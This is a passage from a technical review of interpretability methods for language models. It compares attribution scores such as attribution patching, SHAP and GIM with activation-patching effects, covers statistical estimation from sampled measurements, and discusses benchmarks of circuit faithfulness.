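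The individual runs, each a separately trained model, give a 95 per cent t interval for the mean correlation of 0.65 to 0.79 for reversal and 0.09 to 0.45 for sorting, so the difference between the tasks is well supported. One sorting model had a correlation of −0.18.

These figures are not error rates for attribution patching, because the attribution scores behind them are weight gradients. A weight gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights. It does not involve δ, so it doesn't measure how far the intervention moves the activation. The gradients also tended to shrink from early to late layers, with averages of 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052 on sorting, which pushed early heads up the ranking. In a preliminary check on one model, Ye used activation patching as the reference and found a correlation of −0.445, but the attribution was still a weight gradient.

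Removing a component on its own can also understate its importance if others perform the same function. On the sorting task, removing the heads with high gradients and small effects one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. There were 35 such heads across ten models, or 3.5 per model, so the individual losses add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss is about four times that. Ye reports a factor of 14 because that ratio compares the joint loss with the average loss for a single head. The fourfold difference is strong evidence of redundancy, and some of the heads that the gradient seemed to overrate do matter as a group.

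In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on 116 sparse-autoencoder features in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging how much each input changes the prediction when added, over the possible orders of adding them. Here the prediction came from a probe, a separate classifier trained on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. To measure effects, they increased one feature at the last token and recorded how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

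The Spearman correlation between the sizes of the SHAP scores and the effects was 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network. Both remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With signs included, the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, and neither was significant. The attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80.

SHAP can explain the probe perfectly and still fail this test, because the language model may not use a feature the way the probe does. The preference for "wonderful" is also an imperfect measure of sentiment. It moved in the expected direction in 70 per cent of cases when Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause with a known sentiment, and in 77 per cent when they deleted a sentiment word. Zhang and Wang's correlations above 0.999 come from the same language model and type of component. The two studies use different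 tasks and correlation coefficients, but most of the gap probably arises because Zhang and Wang computed gradients and patching effects for the same output.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that inactive features can distort a comparison. With the linear probe, SHAP scores for the individual sentence had a mean correlation of 0.414 with the effects of removing features, while scores averaged over all sentences had a mean correlation of −0.269. Removing an inactive feature has no effect, and only the sentence's own scores reflect which features are active. Among active features alone, the averaged scores did slightly better, at 0.285 compared with 0.202.

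Some methods do not try to estimate the effects of single components. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns scores by training. Each training step keeps a random number of the highest-scored components, partly replaces the activations of the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. If two heads do the same work, one may be enough to preserve the answer, so the other can get a low score even though their individual effects are equal. A weak rank correlation with activation patching would therefore not be a fault in such a method.

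### How far the figures can be compared

The comparisons of scores with measured effects differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Components | Inputs | Attribution and reference | Agreement | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | Edges | Docstring prompts | Attribution patching, activation patching | Pearson 0.52 | None |
| Zhang and Wang | 144 to 1,024 heads | IOI, Greater-Than and factual prompts | Attribution patching, activation patching | Kendall 0.35 to 0.72 | p-values |
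| Zhang and Wang | About 2,500 features per layer | 50 IOI prompts | Attribution patching, activation patching | Pearson above 0.999 | None |
| *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* | Layers | 10,000 steps from ten tasks | Attribution patching, activation patching | Spearman 0.972 and 0.097 | p-values |
| Ye | 20 heads and MLP blocks | 50 batches of number lists | Weight gradients, accuracy lost | Spearman 0.72 and 0.27 | Standard deviation over trained models |
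| Nadaf | 64 attention and MLP blocks | One answer pair per correlation | Direct contribution, activation patching | Spearman −0.445 to +0.125 | p-values |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | 116 features | 2,000 film reviews | SHAP on a probe, change in the model's output | Spearman 0.256 and 0.279 | Corrected p-values |

None of these agreement figures has an interval computed by resampling prompts. Their order is weak evidence of which method is best, because changing the components or the intervention can affect agreement more than changing the method.

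Zhang and Wang measured some of these influences while keeping the method fixed. For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, attribution patching had a median error of 7.4 per cent when they corrupted prompts with a random token, 16.1 per cent when they took activations from another prompt, and 18.3 per cent when they set activations to zero. The choice of output metric mattered less. For neurons in one layer of Pythia-410M, the error was 33.3 per cent (27.9 to 38.7) with the raw logit and 40.9 per cent (35.0 to 46.8) with the log probability.

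Comparisons within a study are more informative. Zhang and Wang's table is good evidence that attribution patching is less accurate for the strongest heads on factual completion than on IOI, because the gap appears in every model tested on both. The π0.5 results show that the method can fail badly in a model of practical interest. But no published coefficient reliably predicts the method's accuracy on a new model or task, so an analyst who relies on the scores there needs to measure at least some of the effects.

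## What can be learned when only a few effects can be measured?

Suppose a model has 10,000 components and an analyst can patch only 300 of them. The analyst can then compute some measures of agreement but not others, and how the 300 were chosen also matters.

### What each measure needs

To calculate precision against a fixed effect size, an analyst needs to measure the effects of only the selected components. If the analyst patches the 100 highest-scored components and 60 of them have an effect of at least 0.1, the precision is 60 per cent, regardless of the effects of the other 9,900.

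Computing recall also requires the total number of components above the threshold. *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility* describes the same problem for search engines and estimates such a total from a sample. The researchers read 200 documents from a collection of about 46,000 and estimated that between 41,768 and 42,687 documents in the collection were useful. The interval is narrow partly because they divided the collection into groups of similar documents and sampled each group separately.

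Strong components are usually rare, which makes their number much harder to estimate. Suppose the analyst patches 200 of the other 9,900 components at random and two of them exceed 0.1. This suggests that 99 of the 9,900 do, so the estimated recall is 60/(60 + 99), or 38 per cent. But the 95 per cent interval for that count runs from 12 to 353, which gives an interval for recall of 15 to 83 per cent.

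Computing top-k precision requires knowing the true top k, and any unmeasured component could belong to it. Captured effect has the same problem, because its denominator is the summed effect of the true top k.

Rank correlation is easier to estimate, as long as the components are sampled at random. By a standard approximation, a Spearman correlation of 0.80 over 50 components gives an interval of about 0.66 to 0.89 for the full set, and the same correlation over 200 components gives about 0.74 to 0.85. The choice of prompts adds further uncertainty.

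A correlation computed only on the highest-scored components can be badly wrong, because they are not a random sample. In the ten-head example, if the analyst patches only the five heads that each method scores highest, the Spearman correlation is 0.90 for Method 1 and 0.40 for Method 2. Over all ten heads, the correlations are 0.32 and 0.93, so Method 2 does better.

Statisticians call this range restriction. The simulations in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) show that the correlation between admitted students' characteristics and their later performance depends as much on the selection process as on any causal relation. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) reports that the Pearson and Spearman correlations between automatic quality scores and listeners' ratings of speech recordings both change greatly when computed within groups of similarly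 rated recordings.

If only 20 of the 10,000 components matter, a purely random sample of 50 will include none of them about 90 per cent of the time. A stratified sample avoids this problem. For example, the analyst could patch all of the 100 highest-scored components and 200 of the other 9,900. Each of the 200 then gets a weight of 49.5, the number of components it stands for, and each of the top 100 gets a weight of 1. Without weights, the top 1 per cent of components would count as a third of the data. American Institutes for Research's *wCorr Formulas* describes software that computes Pearson and Spearman correlations with such weights.

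Kendall's tau needs a weight for each pair of components, as *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R² via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (2019) explains. In this example, the weight is 1 for a pair from the top 100, 49.5 for a pair with one component from each group, and 2,462 for a pair from the remainder. Multiplying the two components' individual weights gives 2,450 for a pair from the remainder, which is close enough here.

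More generally, the analyst can give each component its own probability of selection, with higher-scoring components more likely to be chosen. Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, show for search engines that this allows unbiased estimates of many ranking measures even when most relevance judgments are missing. Their choice of probabilities generally required at most half as many judgments as earlier sampling rules. Every component needs a nonzero probability, though, because otherwise a false negative with a score of zero could never enter the sample.

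### The cost of verification

Kramár and colleagues use the term verification for patching components in descending order of score. The total compute includes both these measurements and the calculation of the scores. Finding the seven strongest heads in GPT-2 takes 27 measurements per prompt pair because one of them, L4H11, has a low score. Calculating the scores adds about four passes, which brings the total to about 31, or 4.4 times the seven measurements that a perfect order would need.

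A few badly scored components can account for much of the compute needed to find all the top components. Kramár and colleagues also plotted the compute needed to find 90 per cent of them, and concluded that their corrected method's remaining false negatives were a small minority. The method was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text passages than on carefully matched prompts.

Computing these curves requires the true effect of every component. An analyst who has measured only part of the list can't tell whether the strongest component is still to come, and so needs a way to bound the effects not yet measured.

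### Bounding missed effects

Kramár and colleagues' diagnostic patches many components at once:

1. Draw a prompt pair at random, and a random set that includes each component with a small probability p, such as 0.01.
2. Patch the whole set in one forward pass and record the change in the output metric.
3. Repeat many times. For each component, subtract the average result of the sets without it from the average result of the sets with it.

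The difference d estimates the component's own effect. To test whether the true effect could be as large as some threshold θ, they compute

t = (θ − |d|) / √(s₊²/m₊ + s₋²/m₋),

where m₊ and m₋ are the numbers of sets with and without the component, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of their results. A large t is evidence that the effect is smaller than θ. The upper bound is the lowest θ at which every component outside the top K passes this test. The number of components requires no further correction, because a missed component with an effect of θ or more would have to pass its own test, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time at 95 per cent confidence.

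The diagnostic assumes that the effect of patching a set is roughly the sum of the individual effects. If pairs of components interact, the estimate for a component is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. If those interactions sum to −2.0, the error is −0.02 at p = 0.01 and −0.06 at p = 0.03. The t-test also assumes that the results are roughly normal and not skewed, but a component that matters only for one rare name would produce skewed results. Kramár and colleagues found the assumption mostly true on inspection, but say that a bootstrap may be more reliable if the analyst has the resources to run one.

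Their published pseudocode also appears to calculate the standard deviation incorrectly, subtracting the squared mean once instead of once for each sample. This overstates the standard deviation whenever the mean is not zero, which makes the bound too loose.

The diagnostic needs many sets to give a tight bound. Suppose each of 10,000 components has a true effect of +0.02 or −0.02. With 10,000 sets and p = 0.01, each component is in about 100 sets, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.02. By chance, the largest of the 10,000 estimates will be close to 0.10, so the 95 per cent bound will be about 0.13. A hundred times as many sets would lower the bound to 0.03.

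On a single prompt pair, 10,000 forward passes are enough to patch every component individually, so the diagnostic would save no compute. It saves compute when there are many prompt pairs, because each set of components is patched on only one pair. Measuring exact effects on 100 pairs would take a million passes. Kramár and colleagues likewise found that, over a set of prompts, the diagnostic took much less compute than patching 1,024 components on every pair.

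A simpler bound needs neither additivity nor normality. The analyst fixes a threshold, patches a random sample of the components that verification didn't reach, and counts how many exceed it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the formula for the case where none do, which medical researchers use when no patient in a small trial has a side effect. If a share π of the remainder exceeds the threshold, the probability of seeing none in n draws is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper limit

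π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300 the limit is 0.99 per cent, which still allows about 100 misses among 10,000 remaining components. Ruling out ten or more misses would take about 2,590 random measurements with no hits, and ruling out even one would take 9,500. The limit applies only to the number of components above the threshold, so any of the 100 possible misses could be the strongest component in the model. Zhang and Wang's gradient-based reliability score could direct some measurements to suspicious components, but those measurements would not be a random sample of the remainder.

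### Correcting a single prompt

Exact measurements can also improve the scores of components that nobody patched. Zhang and colleagues found that, on a single prompt, the errors in many components' scores tend to have the same sign. If most scores are too low by about the same amount, the analyst can estimate that amount from a small sample of components and add it to the remaining scores.

GUIDED-AP uses 256 exact measurements to correct the attribution scores of the neurons in one layer. It sorts the neurons by the size of their scores, divides them into eight equal groups and draws eight neurons from each to form a pilot set of 64. It computes each pilot neuron's residual (its measured effect minus its score) and adds the median residual to the score of every unmeasured neuron. It uses the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest scores outside the pilot set.

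The median matters because a few residuals are very large. If five pilot residuals are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.90, the median is 0.03, which suits a typical neuron, while the mean of 0.21 would make most estimates worse. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task. For IOI in Gemma-2-9B, the median lowered the error by 17.3 per cent compared with using all 256 measurements for verification, while the mean lowered it by only 5.0 per cent. Stratifying the pilot instead of drawing it at random made almost no difference.

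The main baseline uses the same running time to verify more of the largest scores and leaves the rest uncorrected. The table shows how much lower the mean absolute error was with GUIDED-AP. The last column is for the same estimates, but measures error against reference effects whose final step, from the last internal state to the logits, was computed at higher numerical precision.

| Model | Task | Groups of prompts | Reduction in error | Against more precise effects |
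|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | IOI | 100 | 17.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Factual | 100 | 26.2% | 23.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SVA | 100 | 19.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | IOI | 52 | 24.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Factual | 56 | 12.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | SVA | 53 | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | IOI | 10 | 17.3% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Factual | 31 | 17.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | SVA | 40 | 13.7% | 8.0% |

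The smaller reductions in the last column suggest that the shift partly corrected for rounding. Every effect is measured by subtracting the same clean run, so a rounding error in that run changes all effects by the same amount, and the pilot median would include it. Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the gain when they refitted the shift to the more precise values, so rounding is not the main explanation.

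The paired bootstrap over groups of prompts gives an interval of 23.5 to 28.9 per cent for the reduction in Gemma-2-9B on factual completion. The interval for Qwen3-32B on IOI is 11.6 to 22.7 per cent, but it is probably too narrow because only 10 of the planned 100 groups had results for all three layers.

Both methods also reduce errors that are already small. On 30 groups of factual prompts in Gemma-2-9B, the summed error of the raw scores was 1.8 per cent of the summed effects. Verification alone lowered this to 1.7 per cent, and GUIDED-AP lowered it to 1.2 per cent.

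The correction is worthwhile if the best common shift would remove more error than is lost by estimating that shift from a pilot and by not using the pilot measurements for verification instead. For factual completion in Gemma-2-9B, the best common shift would remove about 27.4 per cent of the baseline error. Estimating it from the pilot loses 0.8 percentage points of this, and not using the pilot measurements for verification loses another 0.3, which leaves a gain of 26.2 per cent.

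Skipping the pilot and computing the median residual from the components already verified raised the error in eight of the nine settings, and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma-2-9B. The components with the largest scores have unusual errors, so their median is a poor estimate for the rest. Computing a rank correlation from the verified top scores is the same mistake.

How much time GUIDED-AP saves depends on how accurate the result has to be. To reach an average error of 1 per cent on IOI in Gemma-2-9B, verification alone needed 2,416 measurements and took 16.4 seconds per layer, while GUIDED-AP took 2.1 seconds. On SVA, verification alone needed only 32 measurements and was faster than GUIDED-AP. On factual completion, GUIDED-AP did not reach the target.

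### Errors that recur across prompts

With many prompts for the same task, the analyst can also learn how far off each component's score usually is. Zhang and colleagues tested this on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 50 groups of prompts for calibration and 100 others for evaluation. For each model and task, they made 1,600 exact measurements on the calibration prompts, starting with the largest scores on each prompt. They added each head's mean residual to its mean score on the evaluation prompts. Unmeasured heads kept their scores.

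They compared this with curvature probes, which perturb all heads at once in random directions and estimate the curvature for every head, whatever its score. The table shows the change in the error of the average effects, relative to uncorrected attribution patching:

| Model | Task | Heads with measurements | Correction from measurements | Correction from curvature probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
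| Qwen3-8B | IOI | 121 of 1,152 | +5% | −33% |
| Qwen3-8B | Factual | 145 of 1,152 | −75% | −46% |
| Qwen3-8B | SVA | 265 of 1,152 | −19% | −12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IOI | 163 of 784 | +52% | −8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual | 141 of 784 | −79% | −46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SVA | 217 of 784 | −25% | +1% |

The factual results are impressive because the correction covered fewer than a fifth of the heads and needed no measurements on the evaluation prompts. For SVA, the study does not claim to have established a gain from the exact measurements.

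Zhang and colleagues attribute the 52 per cent increase to selection bias. They measured a head only on prompts where its score was large, and its error may be different on the other prompts. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true mean residual and is less than twice as large. For example, if a head's mean residual is 0.10 over all prompts but 0.25 on the prompts where its score is large, adding 0.25 changes the mean error from 0.10 to −0.15. The probes don't select heads by score, and they slightly lowered the error in the same setting. This result fits the selection bias explanation but doesn't prove it.

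The 1,600 measurements are worth making only for analyses of many prompts. Where the corrections helped, the projected break-even point was between about 500 and 2,700 prompts. For 100 prompts, using the same compute for verification was better in every setting. Averaging the 1,600 measured effects without the scores gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using those effects to correct the scores.

Zhang and colleagues also used past errors to choose which heads to patch on each new prompt. Choosing heads requires only the expected size of the error, whereas correcting a score also requires its sign. For example, a head whose residual is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest needs no average correction, but it is well worth measuring on every prompt. With 16 measurements per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, choosing heads this way lowered the error on IOI by 12 per cent in Qwen3-8B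 but raised it by 29 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. At 1,000 prompts, verifying the largest scores won 108 of 120 comparisons, and no learned method beat it in any of them.

Lower error did not reliably improve recall of the ten largest effects. On single prompts, recall was nearly perfect with or without the correction. Adding the same number to all unmeasured scores can't change their signed order, so it is unlikely to correct a false negative. Across prompts, neither average correction produced an established gain in recall. In one setting for IOI in Qwen3-8B, choosing measurements with the probes lowered the error by 11 per cent, but recall fell from 99.2 to 97.0 per cent. An analyst who wants a list of the strongest heads should therefore judge a correction by recall, or by the number of measurements needed to find those heads.

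### Separate measurements for fitting and testing

A correction nearly always appears to help on the measurements used to fit it. Suppose three pilot residuals are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Subtracting their median of 0.1 lowers their total absolute error by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.3. But if three other components have residuals of −0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, the same shift raises their total from 0.4 to 0.5.

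Which data must be held out for testing depends on the claim. A shift fitted on one prompt is meant to apply to the other components on that prompt, so testing it requires components outside the pilot. A correction for each head's recurring error is meant to apply to new prompts, so the test can use the same heads but needs different prompts. No template should appear in both the fitting and test sets in that case.

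Choosing among methods is also a form of fitting. Suppose ten corrections all have a true correlation of 0.70 with the reference effects, and the measured correlations have independent standard errors of 0.05. The highest of the ten measured correlations will average about 0.78. *Selective Correlations* (2014) describes this bias in brain imaging, where researchers picked the brain regions with the highest correlations and reported those correlations from the same data. Stricter selection makes the bias larger. Choosing the method on one set of prompts and reporting its agreement on another avoids this bias.

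*Certified Circuits* (2026) builds a similar separation into the search for circuits. The method repeats the search on random subsets of the prompts and guesses from the results whether each component belongs to the circuit. It then draws fresh subsets to test each guess, and leaves a component undecided if the evidence is weak. The fresh subsets still come from the original dataset, so the guarantee covers datasets that differ from it by a limited number of edits. Claims about a new template require prompts from that template.

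The analyst can also use the 300 random components from the simple bound to test a correction once, provided that the analyst didn't use them to fit it. If the test reveals a strong component that the scores missed and the analyst changes the method to catch it, the new method needs a new sample, because those 300 measurements have now been used for fitting.

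## Does agreement with single-component effects make an attribution faithful?

A reference effect is measured by changing one component in one particular way. An attribution method can reproduce that effect exactly and still misrepresent the model, because a different intervention might have given a different effect, and because components can interact in ways that changing one at a time doesn't reveal.

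### The reference depends on the intervention

Before patching a head, the analyst has to choose what to put in place of its activation. The usual choices are the value from a corrupted prompt, the mean over many prompts, or zero. Suppose two heads each output a single number, and every unit of that number adds 0.4 to the logit difference:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the clean prompt | 5.5 | 1.0 |
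| Activation on the corrupted prompt | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| Mean activation over many prompts | 5.0 | 0 |
| Effect of inserting the corrupted-prompt value | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Effect of inserting the mean | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Effect of inserting zero | −2.2 | −0.4 |

Head 2 has the larger effect with the first two replacements, but Head 1 has the larger effect with zero because it mostly supplies a constant, which zeroing removes. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that zeroing an activation affects the output if the activation matters for any aspect of the prompt, while replacing it with its value from a corrupted prompt isolates what differs between the two inputs.

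Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how such choices change the list of important heads. They corrupted 500 IOI prompts in two ways, either by swapping the repeated name for the other name or by adding random noise to its embedding, the vector that represents it. They then restored one head of GPT-2 Small at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. The table shows the heads they detected with the probability of the right name as the metric, grouped by their known roles in the IOI circuit:

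| Role | Heads with this role | Detected with name swap | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate token | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 6 | 6 |

Each corruption detects six heads, but the sets differ. The heads detected also depend on the metric. The name swap detects both negative name movers when the metric is the logit difference instead of the probability. A probability that is already low after the corruption has little room to fall, so measuring it can miss components that push against the right answer.

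Noise even reversed the sign of one effect. Head 10 in layer 0 helps the model notice the repeated name on clean prompts, but under noise it seemed to lower performance. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise, which suggests that the noise had broken the mechanism they wanted to measure. An attribution method that matched this reference perfectly would score a helpful head as harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by swapping tokens and measuring effects with the logit difference.

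### Effects that do not add up

Suppose a behaviour depends only on two heads, P and Q, and the output metric is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. The table shows the effects of corrupting the heads in the clean run and of restoring them in the corrupted run:

| | Corrupt P | Corrupt Q | Corrupt both | Restore P | Restore Q | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
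| Both heads are necessary | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Each head contributes half | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, a method that agrees perfectly with the effects of corrupting one head at a time would give both a score of zero, although corrupting both removes the behaviour. If both heads are necessary, corrupting either one removes the behaviour, so each seems responsible for all of it, and the two effects add up to twice the joint effect.

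Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to OR and AND gates. Restoring finds both inputs of an OR gate, and corrupting finds both inputs of an AND gate. An analyst does not know in advance which kind a model contains, so it helps to measure the effects of both restoring and corrupting. In the table, the two effects of a head are equal in size only when the heads do not interact.

Averaging over the two orders of corrupting the heads divides the credit between them sensibly. If either head is enough, corrupting P has no effect when it comes first and an effect of −1 when it comes second, so the average is −0.5. But the average is also −0.5 if both heads are necessary or if each contributes half, so it no longer predicts what happens when someone removes only one head.

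Redundancy in language models is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70 per cent of what the disrupted component contributed. A head that adds 2.0 to the logit difference would then have a measured effect of only 0.6. In Ye's sorting models, removing a group of heads together reduced accuracy by about four times the sum of the losses from removing each head alone.

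The opposite case arises when one component combines the outputs of several others. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the head alone doesn't recover "Prize" if "Peace" is still corrupted, but restoring the neuron alone does, because its saved activation already reflects both words. The effect of restoring a late component can therefore include the effects of everything before it.

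Even exact single effects can produce a poor circuit. Suppose a model's logit difference is 3 if P or Q is active, plus 1 if a third head, R, is active. An analyst adds heads to a circuit one at a time, starting with the largest effect, and keeps the rest corrupted. The percentages show how much of the full model's logit difference of 4 the circuit recovers:

| Basis for the order | Order | One head | Two heads | Three heads |
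|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of corrupting one head | R, P, Q | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Effects of restoring one head | P, Q, R | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Joint effects | P, R, Q | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Corrupting one head at a time ranks R first, because P and Q can each compensate for the loss of the other. But restoring one head at a time ranks both P and Q above R, even though restoring the second adds nothing once the first is restored.

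### Testing circuits against the full model

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests methods in much this way. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, keep the highest-scored edges of a model, give all the other edges their values from a corrupted prompt, and measure the logit difference m. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C to the full model N as

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

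where ∅ is the model with every component corrupted. If the full model has a logit difference of 3, the fully corrupted model −1 and the circuit 2, then f is 3/4. The ground truth here is the behaviour of the full model on the same prompts, not the effect of any one edge.

f can exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two summaries of the curve of f against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better. If f were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be high, at 1.5, but CMD would be 0.5 because the circuits exaggerate the behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses the same two measures.

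Large circuits account for most of both areas. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the edges and join the points with straight lines. On this grid, the circuit with half of all edges accounts for 40 per cent of the result, and the six sizes up to 5 per cent together account for only 7 per cent. Researchers who want to understand a mechanism usually study small circuits, so the left end of the curve matters to them as well as the total.

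Exact edge effects did not always produce the best circuits. The table shows the CMD for two tasks, IOI and multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. Its last column comes from a network with a planted circuit and runs from 0 to 1, with higher values better:

| Edge scores | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
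| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact effects of single edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

In GPT-2 the exact effects did best, but in Qwen they did much worse than attribution patching, which only approximates them. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they used fewer prompts for the exact effects, which take a long time to compute, and because single-component effects may predict joint effects poorly.

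The second reason can't easily explain this gap, because attribution patching also estimates the effects of single edges, so its errors would have to improve the circuits by accident. Zhang and Wang's results also count against this reason. They applied their five-step second-order correction to single edges, which should bring the scores closer to the exact effects, and obtained a CMD of 0.018 for IOI and 0.027 for multiple choice in the same Qwen model. The gap is therefore more likely due to the small number of prompts or a difference in how the researchers computed the exact effects.

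The choice of replacement value also affected the results. Mueller and colleagues ran attribution patching with values from corrupted prompts and with mean values. The corrupted-prompt values gave a lower CMD in all 11 combinations of task and model, for example 0.03 compared with 0.29 for IOI in GPT-2. The researchers point out that the test also uses corrupted prompts, so it favours scores computed in the same way. On the planted circuit, where the right answer does not depend on a replacement value, the means did slightly better, at 0.78 compared with 0.73.

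A fixed protocol makes methods comparable, but a different protocol could give different scores. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, apparently reasonable changes to the way a circuit's faithfulness is measured often affected the score significantly.

### Planted circuits

With a planted circuit, the analyst knows which edges are right. InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained to carry out known algorithms in known components. Mueller and colleagues followed its approach and trained a model with a known circuit for IOI. They measured each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random edge from the circuit scores higher than a random edge from outside it. Scores unrelated to the circuit would give about 0.5.

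The exact effects scored 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Noise from too few prompts would move the score towards 0.5, not below it. Reversing the order of the edges would raise it to 0.72, almost the same as attribution patching's 0.73, so the two methods may have treated signs differently. If so, the result is not evidence that exact effects fail to find the circuit.

Planted circuits provide an undisputed reference, but only for models built to contain one. Training may spread an ordinary model's behaviour over many redundant parts, in which case there may be no unique list of edges to recover. A method can also lose points for correctly measuring that an edge of the planted circuit has no effect on the test prompts.

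### Hypothesis tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested complete circuits from earlier research instead of the scores behind them. They used three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better on a random prompt, to within 10 percentage points.
- Independence: after the researchers knock out the circuit, the performance of the remaining edges should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
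- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should change the output more than removing an edge from a path that the researchers added at random.

Two circuits from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights, passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating earlier text, found in a small transformer, passed the independence and minimality tests. The docstring circuit passed only the minimality test, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 Small failed all three.

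The equivalence test gives limited information because it counts how often the circuit's logit difference is above or below the model's and ignores the size of the gap. A circuit that was 0.01 too low on every prompt would fail, while one that was 2.0 too high on half the prompts and 2.0 too low on the rest would pass. Passing also means only that the data did not reveal a difference, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often a poor circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests.

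Shi and colleagues also used more flexible tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. But about 20 per cent of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50 per cent in the Greater-Than circuit could be removed with little change in faithfulness, measured as the squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's. Many edges in a published circuit may therefore be unnecessary, even when the circuit performs far better than chance.

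Knocking out the whole model with corrupted-prompt values reduced faithfulness less than knocking out only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit. This did not happen when the researchers used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit, so the choice of replacement value is as much of a problem for groups as for single heads.

### The disagreement over GIM

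Studies of GIM reach opposite conclusions because they compare it with different references. Edin, Christensen and colleagues designed it to estimate what happens when several interacting parts change together (*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, 2025). They compare measuring one part's effect at a time to judging a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot and either shot would kill, stopping one makes no difference, so each seems innocent.

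They found the same structure inside attention. Suppose a head reads from three tokens with attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, and the tokens supply values of 1, 1 and 0. Softmax gives weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, so the output is 0.991. Lowering the first score to 0 moves most of its weight to the second token, which supplies the same value, so the output falls by only 0.009. Lowering both high scores to 0 reduces the output by 0.324.

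The gradient misses the joint effect for the same reason. If gₖ is the gradient of the output with respect to attention weight sₖ, the gradient with respect to the score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

The gradient is only 0.0045 because gⱼ − gₖ is zero for tokens that supply the same value, and sₖ is tiny for the remaining token. GIM calculates the softmax gradient at a temperature of 2, which evens out the weights to 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The product of the first and last weights is then 0.030. Multiplying this by the change of 4 and adding over both scores gives 0.24, or 0.12 after also dividing by the temperature. The ordinary gradient gives 0.04. GIM is closer than the ordinary gradient to the joint effect of 0.324, but much further from the single effect of 0.009.

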